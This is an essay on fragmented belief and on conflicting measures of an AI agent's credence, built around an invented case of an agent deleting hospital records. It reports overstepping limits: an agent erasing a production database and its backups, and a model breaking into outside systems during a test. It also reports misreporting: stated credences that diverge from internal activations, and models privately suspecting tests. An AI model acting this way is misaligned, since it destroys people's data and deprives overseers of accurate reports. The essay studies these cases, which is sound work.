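# Fragmented belief and AI agents whose measures of credence conflict

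## What does it mean for an AI agent's measures of credence to conflict?

An AI agent's credence that an action will do harm is how strongly it believes the harm will follow, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers can estimate this credence from what the agent writes, what it chooses, and the activity inside the network that runs it. These estimates sometimes conflict. For example, an agent may write that a step is safe while its internal activity resembles the activity that usually accompanies dangerous steps. Philosophers have described something similar in people, which they call fragmented belief. On this view, one mind can store conflicting information and draw on different parts of it in different situations. Such conflicts matter for blame because, in both law and ordinary morality, people judge an act partly by what the person who did it foresaw.

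### Credences, models and probes

Someone who is 80% confident that a claim is true has a credence of 0.8 in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out a simple link between credence and action, based on betting. A person with a credence of 0.8 in rain should be willing to pay up to $80 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains. The link is loose. Refusing a bet does not prove doubt, because a person who hates the anxiety of gambling may refuse a cheap ticket on something they are sure of.

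A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units connected by adjustable numerical weights. Developers first train it to predict the next word or word fragment in a text, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Engineers call it an "agent" once developers connect it to tools and databases, so that its output can run a command or delete a file as well as answer a question. Philosophers dispute how much agency it has in a richer sense.

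The model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between its input text and its output text. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer or the action. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of this text can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is correct, so the text may not be an accurate transcript of the computation.

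Researchers therefore look at the activations too. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to estimate some quantity from the activations alone. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether a person thinks a claim is true. Other tools turn activations into sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one, which the company applied to a test of whether its Claude models would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. In 16% of cases, the sentences suggested that the model suspected a test, although it never wrote that it did. The tool sometimes invents details that were never in the text, so its output is not conclusive.

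A measure of an agent's credence may target its stated credence, which the agent expresses in its answers or written reasoning, or its acting credence, which guides the choice in question. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al., 2026) tests whether the two coincide. If a model's stated probability is the belief behind its choices, then someone who already knows that probability should learn nothing more about the outcome from seeing the choice.

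### The storage volume

Suppose an AI agent is clearing out a hospital's servers and is about to delete a storage volume, a block of disk space that the hospital rents from a cloud provider. The volume may hold the only copy of some patient records. Deleting it saves costs worth 5 units of value whether or not it holds the records, but destroying the records loses 100 units. Leaving the volume alone gains and loses nothing.

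Before deleting the volume, the agent writes in its chain of thought that the chance of losing the records is 2%. A probe of its activations at the same moment gives 60%, as does a fresh copy of the same model when shown the same evidence and asked for a probability.

The case is invented, but the deletion in it is realistic. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 erased the entire production database of PocketOS, a software company serving rental businesses, along with all its backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misreading of a routine task. The founder blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, a single command could wipe a volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same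 volume as the live data. The cloud provider later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Measures have also disagreed in a real case. In September 2026 Anthropic described a model that broke into outside systems during a test while writing that everything around it was simulated. Fresh copies judged most of the same evidence to be real, and readings of the original model's activations weakly suggested doubts it had not written down.

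Whether the deletion was worth the risk is a matter of expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as the average of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Write *p* for the chance that the records are lost. Deleting then brings 5 units with probability 1 − *p*, and 5 − 100 = −95 units with probability *p*:

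expected utility of deleting = 5(1 − *p*) − 95*p* = 5 − 100*p*

This is above zero, and so better than leaving the volume alone, only if *p* is below 5%. The agent can expect to gain 3 units if *p* is 2%, and to lose 55 if it is 60%.

How to judge the agent now depends on which number was its credence. Three terms from law and ethics describe the difference. Foresight is awareness, before acting, that an action will or may cause a given harm. Recklessness is going ahead despite being aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligence is failing to notice a risk that a reasonable agent would have noticed. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have used in writing their criminal law, distinguishes recklessness from negligence in the same way. Under the Code, a reckless person "consciously disregards" the risk, while a negligent person "should be aware" of it but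 is not.

The evidence, the command and the damage are the same whether the agent's credence was 2% or 60%, but any fault would be of a different kind. If it was 2%, running the command was the right choice given the stakes. Any fault lies in how the agent got to 2% from evidence that led a fresh copy to 60%, which would be something like negligence. If it was 60%, the agent wrote down 2% and then ran a command it believed would probably destroy the records. That looks like recklessness, with the 2% serving as an excuse.

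An observer cannot avoid choosing between the two measures by averaging them. The average of 2% and 60% is 31%, about six times the 5% threshold. Any weighted average that gives the higher figure more than about a twentieth of the weight exceeds 5%, so giving the probe even a little weight amounts in practice to siding with it. Averaging also makes sense only if both numbers are noisy measurements of a single credence, and an agent with two conflicting credences need not have a third one in between.

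The deletion is also evidence of the agent's credence, though weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that weighs outcomes as above and still deletes must be acting on a credence below 5%, but an observer can't see how the agent weighed them. Suppose the agent put the chance of loss at 60% but counted the loss of the records as only 8 units instead of 100. Deleting would then have looked worthwhile to it, since 5 − 0.6 × 8 is just above zero. So the agent may have misjudged the danger, or it may have judged the danger correctly and cared too little, which is what people usually mean by reckless. It may also never have weighed the records, and deleted the volume because that was the next item on its list.

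People who argue about such a case can easily confuse three questions: whether the 60% reading is a belief at all, whether it is this agent's belief, and whether having it would make the agent culpable. Answering one does not settle the others.

### Is the 60% reading a belief at all?

A probe can find information that the model never uses. According to Millière and Buckner, an internal state represents a feature of the world only if it reliably carries information about that feature and the system uses that information. A well-trained probe is evidence only that the state carries the information. To show that the model relies on it, researchers have to alter the state and see whether behaviour changes to match. Until they do, it is safest to call what the probe has found a warning state, meaning an internal state that appears to represent an action as dangerous, whether or not it is a belief.

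Herrmann and Levinstein ask for more, proposing four standards that a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. For the 60% reading, accuracy would require that the probe read high when records were lost and low when they were safe, across many deletions with known results. Coherence would require a reading of about 40% for the claim that the records will survive, and the same 60% however the question is worded. Uniformity would require that the same probe also work on claims unrelated to storage. Use would require that the state help determine what the agent writes or does.

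An older method for measuring people's credences is to offer them bets or pay them for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that it carries over to models. A model cannot collect its winnings, and nobody knows whether it would care about them. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) instead wrote the stakes into the instructions. They gave models 16 differently worded prompts about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision and gave the stakes as a bet, as how much worse one kind of error is than the other, or as a probability threshold. One threshold was 5%, which corresponds to a missed danger being 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The storage volume case has the same ratio, because a wrong deletion leaves the hospital 95 units worse off than restraint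 would have, and needless restraint forgoes 5. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well, which Smolin and Wilder take as a reason to think it useful to talk about models' beliefs.

This result supports the case for belief in general more than it supports the 60% reading. If a belief is whatever best predicts what a system does, the deletion counts against 60%, because an agent with that credence and those stakes would have left the volume alone. If a belief is an internal state with the right function, the reading could still qualify. The state might have inclined the agent towards caution but been outweighed by something stronger, such as the drive to finish the task. Only an experiment on the activations could show whether it had any such effect. Some philosophers think it is a mistake to attribute beliefs of any kind to language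 models, an objection that applies to the 2% as much as to the 60%.

### Is it the agent's belief?

Both readings are 60%, but one comes from the activations of the agent that deleted the volume and the other comes from a fresh copy. The copy has the same weights but has not done the same work or written the same reasoning.

How much that matters is partly an empirical question, and Smolin and Wilder measured it. They had two models reason about each case several times from the same starting point, then asked repeatedly for a probability at the end of each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case was due to differences between the lines of reasoning. Answers from one line still helped to predict decisions on another, so copies of a model do share much of their outlook. But a copy that starts afresh can honestly give a different probability from the copy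 that acted. In the hospital case, the acting agent may have reasoned its way down to 2% over many pages of work. The fresh copy's 60% would then show what the evidence supported and what this model was able to conclude from it, but not what the acting agent thought at the time.

An underlying question is what "the agent" refers to. Smolin and Wilder list several candidates from the philosophical literature: the model as trained, a single running instance together with its text so far, or the model while it plays a particular character. The model as trained might have a belief that the instance that pressed delete lacks.

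The probe reading avoids this problem because it comes from the right instance, but a state inside an agent is not automatically a state *of* the agent. A driver's foot may start towards the brake before the driver has noticed the child in the road, and most people would hesitate to say that the driver already believed a child was there. The theory of fragmented belief offers a middle position, on which the 60% can belong to the agent as part of a fragment, a body of belief or credence that the agent draws on in some situations and not in others. Each fragment has an access condition, which is the question, task or setting that makes it available to guide the agent. A direct request for a probability might meet that condition when a long clean-up job does not.

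### Would having it make the agent culpable?

Even if the 60% is a belief and it is the agent's, it does not directly follow that the agent is to blame. Recklessness under the Model Penal Code requires conscious disregard of a risk, and the agent may not count as aware of the risk if its credence was stored somewhere it could not reach while it worked. Courts and philosophers disagree even about people in this position, such as a parent who knows that the baby is in the back seat and forgets. The agent also cannot be culpable under the Code, which applies to natural persons and, where relevant, to corporations and other associations, because software is none of these.

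The agent can still be at fault if the 60% turns out not to be a belief. Negligence requires only a risk that a reasonable agent would have noticed, not awareness of that risk. The fresh copy's answer may be better evidence of negligence, since it suggests that the danger was apparent from the available evidence, whatever the acting agent made of it. The people around the agent also have their own credences. If an engineer saw the probe's 60% reading and let the deletion go ahead, what the engineer foresaw does not depend on whether the agent believed anything.

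## What do philosophers mean by fragmented belief?

People with fragmented beliefs have information that they can use for some purposes and not for others. The idea revises a simpler picture, on which people can use everything they believe whenever they act. The philosopher David Lewis published a counterexample to that picture in his 1982 paper "Logic for Equivocators", using his own confusion as the example.

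### Lewis's beliefs about Princeton

Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton, New Jersey, ran roughly east–west, that the railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three.

In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, the philosopher Andy Egan describes how someone with these beliefs might behave. When asked which way is north, Lewis points across the street if he is on Nassau Street and along the track if he is on the train. In both places he says that the street and the railway are parallel, and he gets from one to the other by walking at right angles to them.

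Frank Ramsey, writing in the 1920s, described belief as a map by which we steer. Many formal models of belief give each person exactly one map. Some represent it as a set of possible worlds, which are the complete ways things could be that the person has not ruled out. Others represent it as a credence function, which assigns a credence to every claim the person might consider. Neither kind of model can represent Lewis's beliefs. No possible world contains an east–west street parallel to a north–south railway, so at most two of his three claims can be true in any one world. If his credences in the three claims obey the laws of probability, they can therefore add up to no more than 2. That means they cannot all be above two thirds, yet he seems to have been confident of each claim.

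Egan thinks we can't fix this account by letting the map contradict itself, because that would misdescribe what Lewis does. It is hard to say how anyone would act on the belief that Princeton is geometrically impossible, but presumably they would hesitate, pick directions at random, or read up on unusual geometries. Lewis does none of this. On the street he acts as if he had a consistent map on which the street and the railroad both run east–west, and on the train he acts as if he had a consistent map on which both run north–south.

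Lewis thought his beliefs formed a fragmented body, which "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another". Egan, borrowing an image from Seth Yalcin, compares such a mind to an atlas that a person uses one page at a time. Both of Lewis's pages include the belief that the lines are parallel, so he always uses it, but his beliefs about compass directions change with the page. The one-map model is wrong because what guides one piece of a person's behaviour need not guide all of it.

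### Beliefs that are not always in use

Lewis's case involves contradictory beliefs, but Egan argues that people also fail to use beliefs that are consistent. A woman called Lucille, asked to name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, hesitates and says that she doesn't know. Asked whether the child's name was Gretl, she says yes, of course. Both answers call for the same information. A high credence in "Gretl" before anyone asked would explain her confident yes but not her hesitation, and a low one would explain only the hesitation.

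Another of Egan's cases involves a friend from graduate school who was watching a film on television during a thunderstorm when the power to the house went out. Unable to keep watching, the friend went upstairs to check email instead and flipped the switch on the computer, which had no power either. The friend knew that the computer needed power, and would have found the question silly if someone had asked. But going upstairs was a deliberate act, and the obvious explanation is that the friend expected the computer to work. Egan concludes that philosophers should stop assuming that beliefs are "always on".

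Even if beliefs come and go, and Lucille acquires hers only when she hears the name, we still need to describe what information she can reach and under what conditions. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, consider the idea that beliefs come and go for a man called Jack, who can give a neighbour's apartment number when he hears her name but cannot give her name when he hears the number. Something about Jack before he hears her name must explain why he finds the apartment number so easily. If it is a stored memory that becomes a belief only when he recalls it, then a full description of Jack has to include which questions will bring the memory back. Elga and Rayo are asking only for this kind of description.

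Robert Stalnaker had made a similar point in his book *Inquiry* (1984). *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang, 2023) quotes at length a passage in which he holds that a person can be in two stable belief states at once, each of which explains what they do in a different kind of situation. Both dispositions are present throughout, just as an untouched glass can be both fragile and soluble in acid, so the person need not be switching or wavering between the two states.

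In a later example of Stalnaker's, which Egan retells, both states are active at the same time. Ron plays expert chess in a common room while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. His moves draw on many true beliefs about strategy, but his advice draws on something else. A fragment therefore has to be defined by the kind of behaviour it guides, as well as by when and where it is active.

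Stalnaker also needed separate belief states to reduce what philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience. He identified what a person believes with the set of possible worlds they have not ruled out. If P and "if P then Q" are both true in all of those worlds, then so is Q, and the person counts as believing it. By the same reasoning, they count as believing every logical consequence of their beliefs, which nobody does. With separate states, someone can believe P in one state and "if P then Q" in another without believing Q in either.

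### A family of credence functions

Elga and Rayo turned this idea into a theory of rational choice. Their later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), opens with an example in which Professor Moriarty will explode a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic puzzle by noon. It is seconds before noon, and Moriarty has accidentally left a note with the answer within Watson's easy reach. It is surely rational for Watson to look at it. But standard decision theory represents Watson's beliefs with a single credence function that obeys the laws of probability, and those laws require a credence of 1 in every logical truth. If Watson met that requirement, he would already be certain of the answer, and the small effort of looking at the note would be wasted.

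Simply letting Watson's credences break the laws would excuse too much. Even someone who is bad at logic puzzles should not be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. It would be good to require people to respect obvious entailments like this one and excuse them from the difficult ones, but Elga and Rayo show that no such requirement can work for a single credence function. Take a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, each of which obviously entails the next. A credence function *q* respects an entailment if it gives the conclusion at least as much credence as the premise. If *q* respects every step in the chain, then

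*q*(A₁) ≤ *q*(A₂) ≤ … ≤ *q*(Aₙ)

and so *q*(A₁) ≤ *q*(Aₙ). The function also respects the entailment from the first sentence to the last, even if the steps between them make up a long proof that the person has never seen.

They solve this by giving one person several credence functions. They list the conditions under which the person might have to choose. A "choice condition", their term for an access condition, can be as slight as having a certain word in mind. To each condition *c* they assign a credence function P*c* that obeys the laws of probability, and they call this list an access table. A person in condition *c* should take whichever option has the highest expected utility according to P*c*, regardless of the other rows. For someone whose table has only one row, this is ordinary decision theory. The person has to respect each obvious entailment only in the rows where they are attending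 to the sentences involved, so respecting obvious entailments no longer requires omniscience.

To put invented numbers on the power cut example, suppose that for Egan's friend, reading email has a utility of 5, climbing the stairs has a utility of −1, and staying on the sofa has a utility of 0 whether or not the computer would turn on. If *p* is the friend's credence that the computer will turn on, the expected utility of going upstairs is 5*p* − 1, so the trip is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.2.

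| Condition | Credence that the computer will turn on | Expected utility of going upstairs |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to do now that the film has stopped | 0.95 | 5 × 0.95 − 1 = 3.75 |
| Considering whether the computer needs power from the house | 0.02 | 5 × 0.02 − 1 = −0.9 |

By this rule the friend is right to go upstairs in one condition and right to stay put in the other, although the house, the computer and the friend's tastes are the same in both. No single credence would explain the friend's behaviour as well. The average of the two, 0.485, is high enough to explain the trip, but a person with that credence should say, if asked, that the computer has about an even chance of working in a power cut, and the friend would not say that.

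The conditions under which a person uses a credence matter as much as the credence itself. Elga and Rayo describe a witness to a crime who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. Another witness does the reverse. If we said only that each witness believes the criminal had a beard and also believes he didn't, we would describe them identically, even though they are confused in different ways. Their access tables differ because they show which picture each witness uses for which task.

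Such a table shows less clearly what a person believes. One option is to count people as believing whatever has a high credence in at least one row. Stalnaker relied on a principle of this sort, and Lewis later tentatively adopted one for knowledge. In the power cut example, this principle implies that the friend believes the computer will turn on and also believes that it won't. A second option is to require a high credence in every row, which implies that the friend has no belief about the matter. Elga and Rayo reject both principles. They hold that it is appropriate to say someone believes a claim if the table as a whole predicts enough of what believers in that claim typically say, do, infer and find surprising. By that standard, the friend probably does believe that the computer needs power, despite the trip upstairs, and information that appears in only one narrow row may not count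 as a belief.

### Patterns of behaviour or separate stores?

An access table describes what a person is disposed to do. Elga and Rayo take no position on what in the brain produces those dispositions, just as ordinary decision theorists take no position on how the brain holds a credence of 0.8. They imagine a bar full of aliens with radically different minds. Two of the aliens could still have the same information available for the same purpose, and a good theory should be able to describe that.

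Daniel Greco, in *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence*, also defines fragments by behaviour. Greco thinks believing something means acting in ways that make sense if it is true, which a person can do in some tasks and not in others. In an example he takes from Jack Marley-Payne, a tennis player called Serena plays a cross-court shot at the right moment to wrong-foot her opponent, but can't explain the point afterwards and may even get it wrong. Greco thinks that, for the purpose of playing the shot, she knew it would work. Her choice wasn't a reflex, because reflexes are rigid and her choice of shot varies with the court, her opponent's abilities, and even whether she wants to humiliate the other player. To decide whether a state that a person can't put into words is a belief, Greco therefore asks whether it combines with the person's other beliefs and desires to produce different actions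 in different circumstances.

Wolfgang Schwarz complains that many theories of imperfect reasoners model only the surface data, when we need a model of how people store and retrieve information. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) propose such a model in *The Fragmentation of Belief*. Their fragments are separate data structures in memory, and the mind can open one without opening the others. People automatically remove contradictions within a fragment, but not between fragments. They usually update one fragment at a time, and they may keep copies of the same belief in different fragments. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that people label fragments mainly by where they learned the information, so a fact learned in a café goes into the fragment for that café.

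They defend this against the view that each person has a single web of belief, all of which is available at once and adjusts as a whole to new evidence. In one experiment they cite, Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave people thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and the sixth withdrew the claim. After a ten-minute distraction, the participants answered questions about the fire. Ninety percent of those who had seen the correction still referred to the paint or the gas, for example by blaming burning paint for the toxic fumes. More than 90% could also recall the correction when asked about it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the participants stored the original claim in one fragment and the correction in another, and that questions about causes activated only the first.

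In another study, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people to guess quantities such as the percentage of the world's airports in the United States, and later had them guess again without learning anything new. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess alone, and the benefit was greater after three weeks than after no delay. If people used everything they knew each time, a second guess should only have added noise. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the two guesses came from different fragments with different errors.

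Both experiments are good evidence that people don't use all their information at once, but weaker evidence that they keep it in separate stores. A person with one large memory who searched only part of it each time might also overlook a correction, or make two guesses with partly independent errors. A study by Hupbach and colleagues (2008) bears more directly on storage. Participants memorised a set of everyday objects, and later a second set. Before learning the second set, some of them returned to the original room and were asked about the first. These people later misremembered many objects from the second set as belonging to the first, but not the other way round. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that the reminder reopened the file for the first set, and the new objects went into it. If they are right, what people remember depends on which file was open while they were learning, and not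 only on how they search their memories afterwards.

The two conceptions of a fragment require different evidence. On Elga and Rayo's view, and on Greco's, it is enough that a few conditions account for a wide range of what a person says and does. Lewis's access table would be the same even if neuroscientists found that he had kept all his beliefs about Princeton in a single store. Bendaña and Mandelbaum need evidence about how information enters memory, how it is copied, and what happens when two fragments are active at the same time. They predict that if the two fragments have contradictory contents, the person will remove the contradiction and merge the fragments, though they admit this is speculative.

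Their own account makes the contrast less sharp, however. In a footnote, they say they see no important difference between having two databases, only one of which can be opened at a time, and having one database, only half of which a faulty search can reach. They add that they have no idea how to find out which of these a given mind has. That difference may matter more to someone who wants to know what a person could have brought to mind, because a better search could find what a faulty one missed, but opening a second database may require something outside the person.

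### Norby's case against fragments

In *Against fragmentation*, Aaron Norby argues that fragments are neither real parts of the mind nor a useful way to describe it. His main example is an imaginary man called Magellan, whose beliefs about Apple Street and Banana Street are inconsistent in the same way as Lewis's.

Norby's case against the reality of fragments rests on how memory works. Whether people can recall something depends on cues, how recently they last recalled it and how often they have rehearsed it. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it when given the letters "Sal". These influences act on individual memories, even within the same system. For example, psychologists have evidence that a single system handles knowledge about animals, but a picture of an octopus can bring back what a person knows about octopuses without bringing back what they know about spiders.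 If those beliefs conflict, the person will behave as Magellan does, even though no boundary that psychologists have drawn separates the beliefs.

If fragments are only a way of modelling what people do, then a defender of the model might propose as a law that people act as if a belief is true whenever the fragment that contains it is active. Norby asks what "active" means. If an active fragment is just one that is guiding behaviour, the law means only that people act as if something is true when they act as if it is true. The defender could instead specify the conditions under which people recall each belief, but psychologists discover those conditions without mentioning fragments, so the fragments add nothing.

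The remaining, weaker principle is that a person who believes something will act as if it is true in some circumstances. Norby thinks this is too weak to distinguish belief from other attitudes. If you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I may act for a few minutes as if the tooth is gold, to keep the conversation moving, although I know it isn't. Stalnaker called this acceptance, as opposed to belief, and it meets the weak principle's condition just as well as a belief would.

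Norby worries in part that theorists have too much freedom, because whatever a person does, a theorist can add a row to the table in which that act was the best choice. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, points out that the problem gets worse if values as well as credences can vary between rows, which Elga and Rayo allow. In the power-cut example, a credence of 0.95 explains the trip upstairs, but so does a credence of 0.02 if the person was desperate enough for email to value it at 60 units, since 60 × 0.02 − 1 is just above zero. If every act can be explained this way, the explanations have little content. Egan thinks there should be some pattern of behaviour that would lead us to deny that beliefs were guiding it.

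Elga and Rayo reply that the conditions in a good table should be fine enough to capture as many of the person's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough that the table is still a systematic description and not just a list. This isn't an exact rule for when to add a row, but it gives some guidance. Anyone can tell whether the condition "on Nassau Street" holds without first seeing which way Lewis points. Once we know that he is there and have seen him point, we can predict which way he will direct a tourist and where he will look for the sunset. But a row added after the event to explain a single act doesn't help us predict anything else.

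That also suggests an answer to Norby's octopus. The notion of a fragment would be of little use if people recalled each belief separately, with its own cues. It is useful where people recall beliefs in groups, so that one cue changes a person's whole picture of a topic. Lewis on the train, for example, has a complete alternative layout of the town, which he uses for every question about it, not just which way Nassau Street runs. How often human beliefs are grouped like this is an empirical question, and the answer may well vary by topic.

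Bendaña and Mandelbaum can answer more directly the worry that theorists can posit fragments too freely, because on their view a theorist may posit only as many fragments as the mind's structure contains. They also identify some of what activates a fragment, such as the place where the person learned the information. Their view is still open to Norby's argument about cues, and it depends on psychologists finding divisions that memory research has not yet identified.

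As for acceptance, a defender of fragments can give up the weak principle. On Elga and Rayo's account, a person believes something only if their table predicts enough of the behaviour that goes with believing it. My few minutes of talking as if the tooth were gold aren't nearly enough, since I wouldn't bet on it, repeat it to the police, or be surprised to see a white tooth. This seems to me the right reply to Norby, but it is a problem for anyone who hoped to credit people with a belief on the basis of a single fragment.

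Bjerring and Tang raise the opposite objection, that a theory with few fragments makes people too good at logic. They show that on Stalnaker's model, a person who knows, within one fragment, all the premises of a proof and all the rules it uses also knows the conclusion in that fragment, however long the proof. They argue that this result is a problem for Elga and Rayo too. A theorist could avoid it by splitting the person's knowledge until no fragment held everything the proof needed. But for a long proof from a few simple premises, this would take a great many fragments, which would bring back the worry that a theorist who can multiply fragments at will explains too little.

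### Which information is a person answerable for?

Even a successful theory of fragments would leave some mistakes unexplained. Egan gives the case of a parent who has promised to pick up the children from school, but the promise has slipped the parent's mind while they write comments on a philosophy paper. Carrying on with the comments has the highest expected utility given the information the parent is using, so Elga and Rayo's rule permits it. Yet the parent has plainly gone wrong. Egan says the choice was rational given the information the parent used, but not given the information they should have used.

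The rule may not even fault the parent for failing to stop and think. Elga and Rayo treat thinking as an option like any other, to be chosen when its expected utility is highest. But they calculate that utility with the credences of the condition the person is already in, so a credence that produces a mistake can also make the mistake seem hardly worth checking for. In the power-cut example, suppose that a moment's thought on the sofa would settle whether the computer will work, and that a wasted trip would lose the friend 1 unit of utility. At a credence of 0.95 that the computer will work, the friend sees only a 5% chance that thinking will prevent a wasted trip, so the thought is worth 0.05 units. If thinking uses up more utility than that, the friend should skip it.

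Greco finds that fragmentation makes it hard to apply an older principle in the theory of knowledge, which requires people to base their beliefs on their total evidence. A juror in a complicated civil trial might be able to answer any specific question about what the witnesses said, but be unable to hold all of it in mind while deciding whether the defendant was at fault. Greco suggests that the juror has each piece of evidence for some purposes, but doesn't have all of it for reaching a verdict. That seems a fair description of an honest juror. Greco admits, though, that the principle may rule out nothing if people can always say that some of their evidence wasn't available for the task. Some failures to connect what one knows are innocent, like those of a player who can hit a bullseye but can't explain how. Greco has no general way to tell them from failures that deserve criticism.

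People are not always better off using everything they have stored. Someone driving around Baltimore doesn't need what they know about the streets of New Brunswick, and is better off without the distraction. Egan has also argued that keeping some beliefs apart can limit the damage when people form beliefs in unreliable ways, since a mistake in one fragment then affects fewer of their actions. A good pattern of access brings up the right information for the task, and Egan is unsure whether a person who lacks one is irrational or deficient in some other way.

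An access table for the forgetful parent would show that the promise was available when someone asked about the afternoon's plans, but not while the parent was writing. This would explain why the children were left waiting. Holding the parent responsible also requires a standard for what a parent ought to keep in mind while working, which would have to come from ethics or law.

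## How is a model's credence measured, and how often do the measures agree?

To draw up an access table for an AI agent, researchers would have to estimate its credence in a harm under several conditions. The five main ways to do so are to ask the model for a probability, look up the probability it gives to the words of an answer, ask it the same question many times, observe its choices, or train a probe on its activations. In the most capable models, stated probabilities and choices agree well. Stated confidence agrees much less with the other measures, although most of the studies that found this used small or older models. Nearly all of these studies measured a model's confidence in its own answers rather than its credence that an act will do harm.

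### What each measure could miss

The simplest method is to ask the model. Someone watching the agent in the storage volume case could ask it how likely it is that the volume holds the only copy of some patient records. But the form of the question can matter a great deal. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested three ways of asking five small Qwen2.5 models how confident they were in their answers to factual and mathematical questions. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, picked one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and chose whether to answer or pass when a right answer would gain one point and a wrong one would lose two.

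If the three methods measured the same thing, they should have ranked the questions in much the same order. The correlations between them were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean that two methods agreed perfectly about the order and 0 that one was no guide to the other. The models gave a number of 90 or higher for most questions, yet they passed on 27% of those questions. Under that scoring, a model should answer whenever its confidence is above two thirds, so the models should have answered all of these.

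The second measure is token confidence. A model produces one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Token confidence combines the probabilities of the tokens in an answer into a single figure. It shows how likely the model is to write those words at that point, which depends on phrasing and context as well as on what the model takes to be true. Many commercial providers do not release the token probabilities needed to calculate it.

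Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five models and four question sets, average token confidence in the same answers was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change of text also changed whether token confidence or stated confidence came closer to the true rate of correct answers.

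Token confidence is especially easy to misread in an agent. If the agent in the hospital case gives a probability of 0.99 to the tokens of the delete command, it is almost certain to issue the command, but 0.99 isn't its credence that the command is safe.

The third measure is agreement among repeated samples. Researchers ask the same question many times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate how widely the answers are spread across the groups, a quantity called semantic entropy. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement among ten samples separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as stated confidence did, but took roughly ten times as much computation. Samples can also agree because they share a mistake. A model that overlooks the same danger every time will seem certain that there is no danger. And the share of "yes" answers can differ from the model's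 credence. If a model's credence that the volume holds the records is 60%, and it always gives the more likely answer, it will say "yes" ten times out of ten.

Choices are the most direct evidence of acting credence, because they are what that credence is supposed to explain. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* compares them with stated probabilities in four medical tasks. The models gave the probability of a condition in one conversation, and in another they diagnosed it, ruled it out or declined to decide. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the choice provided some information about the patient's true condition that the stated probability did not. Using the choice as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the condition by an average of only 5 or 6% for GPT-5, but by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model. Inferring a numerical credence from a choice,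 however, requires an assumption about the agent's preferences.

To interpret a probe's output, we need to know what its designers trained it to predict. The 60% in the hospital case might come from a probe trained to predict whether a deletion actually destroyed data. It might also come from one trained on probabilities the model had stated in other cases, and then it would estimate what the model would say if asked.

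Probes can also pick up superficial features of the text. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers to a question would disagree, and compared them with a simple classifier that used only the words of the question. Probes met the researchers' standards in 24 tests. In half of those, at the first layer where the probe worked, it did no better than the word-based classifier. A probe for dangerous deletions might similarly give a high reading whenever "delete" appeared near "patient". Even if a probe avoids this flaw, the state it reads may not be a belief, and the same is true of tools that turn activations into sentences.

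### One credence behind sixteen answers

The best evidence that different measures can agree comes from Smolin and Wilder, who tested whether one number can predict a model's answers to 16 prompts. They used 500 cases from each of three domains. The first consisted of American health-survey participants who might have kidney disease. The second came from transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a killer. In the third, models predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

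They tested nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. One prompt asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rougher judgement, such as "somewhat likely", and 13 asked for a decision. One of the decisions had no stakes. The other 12 formed four sets of three, and each set stated equivalent stakes in three ways: as a threshold, as a bet, and as how much worse one kind of error was than the other. In one set, for example, the threshold was 10%, the bet won nine points or lost one, and one kind of error was nine times as bad as the other. An agent that maximises expected value should make the same choice in all three.

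Smolin and Wilder then supposed that each case had a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's credence, and that all 16 answers depended on *z* and on chance. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, their formula was

log odds of "yes" to *j* = α*j* + β*j* × log odds of *z*

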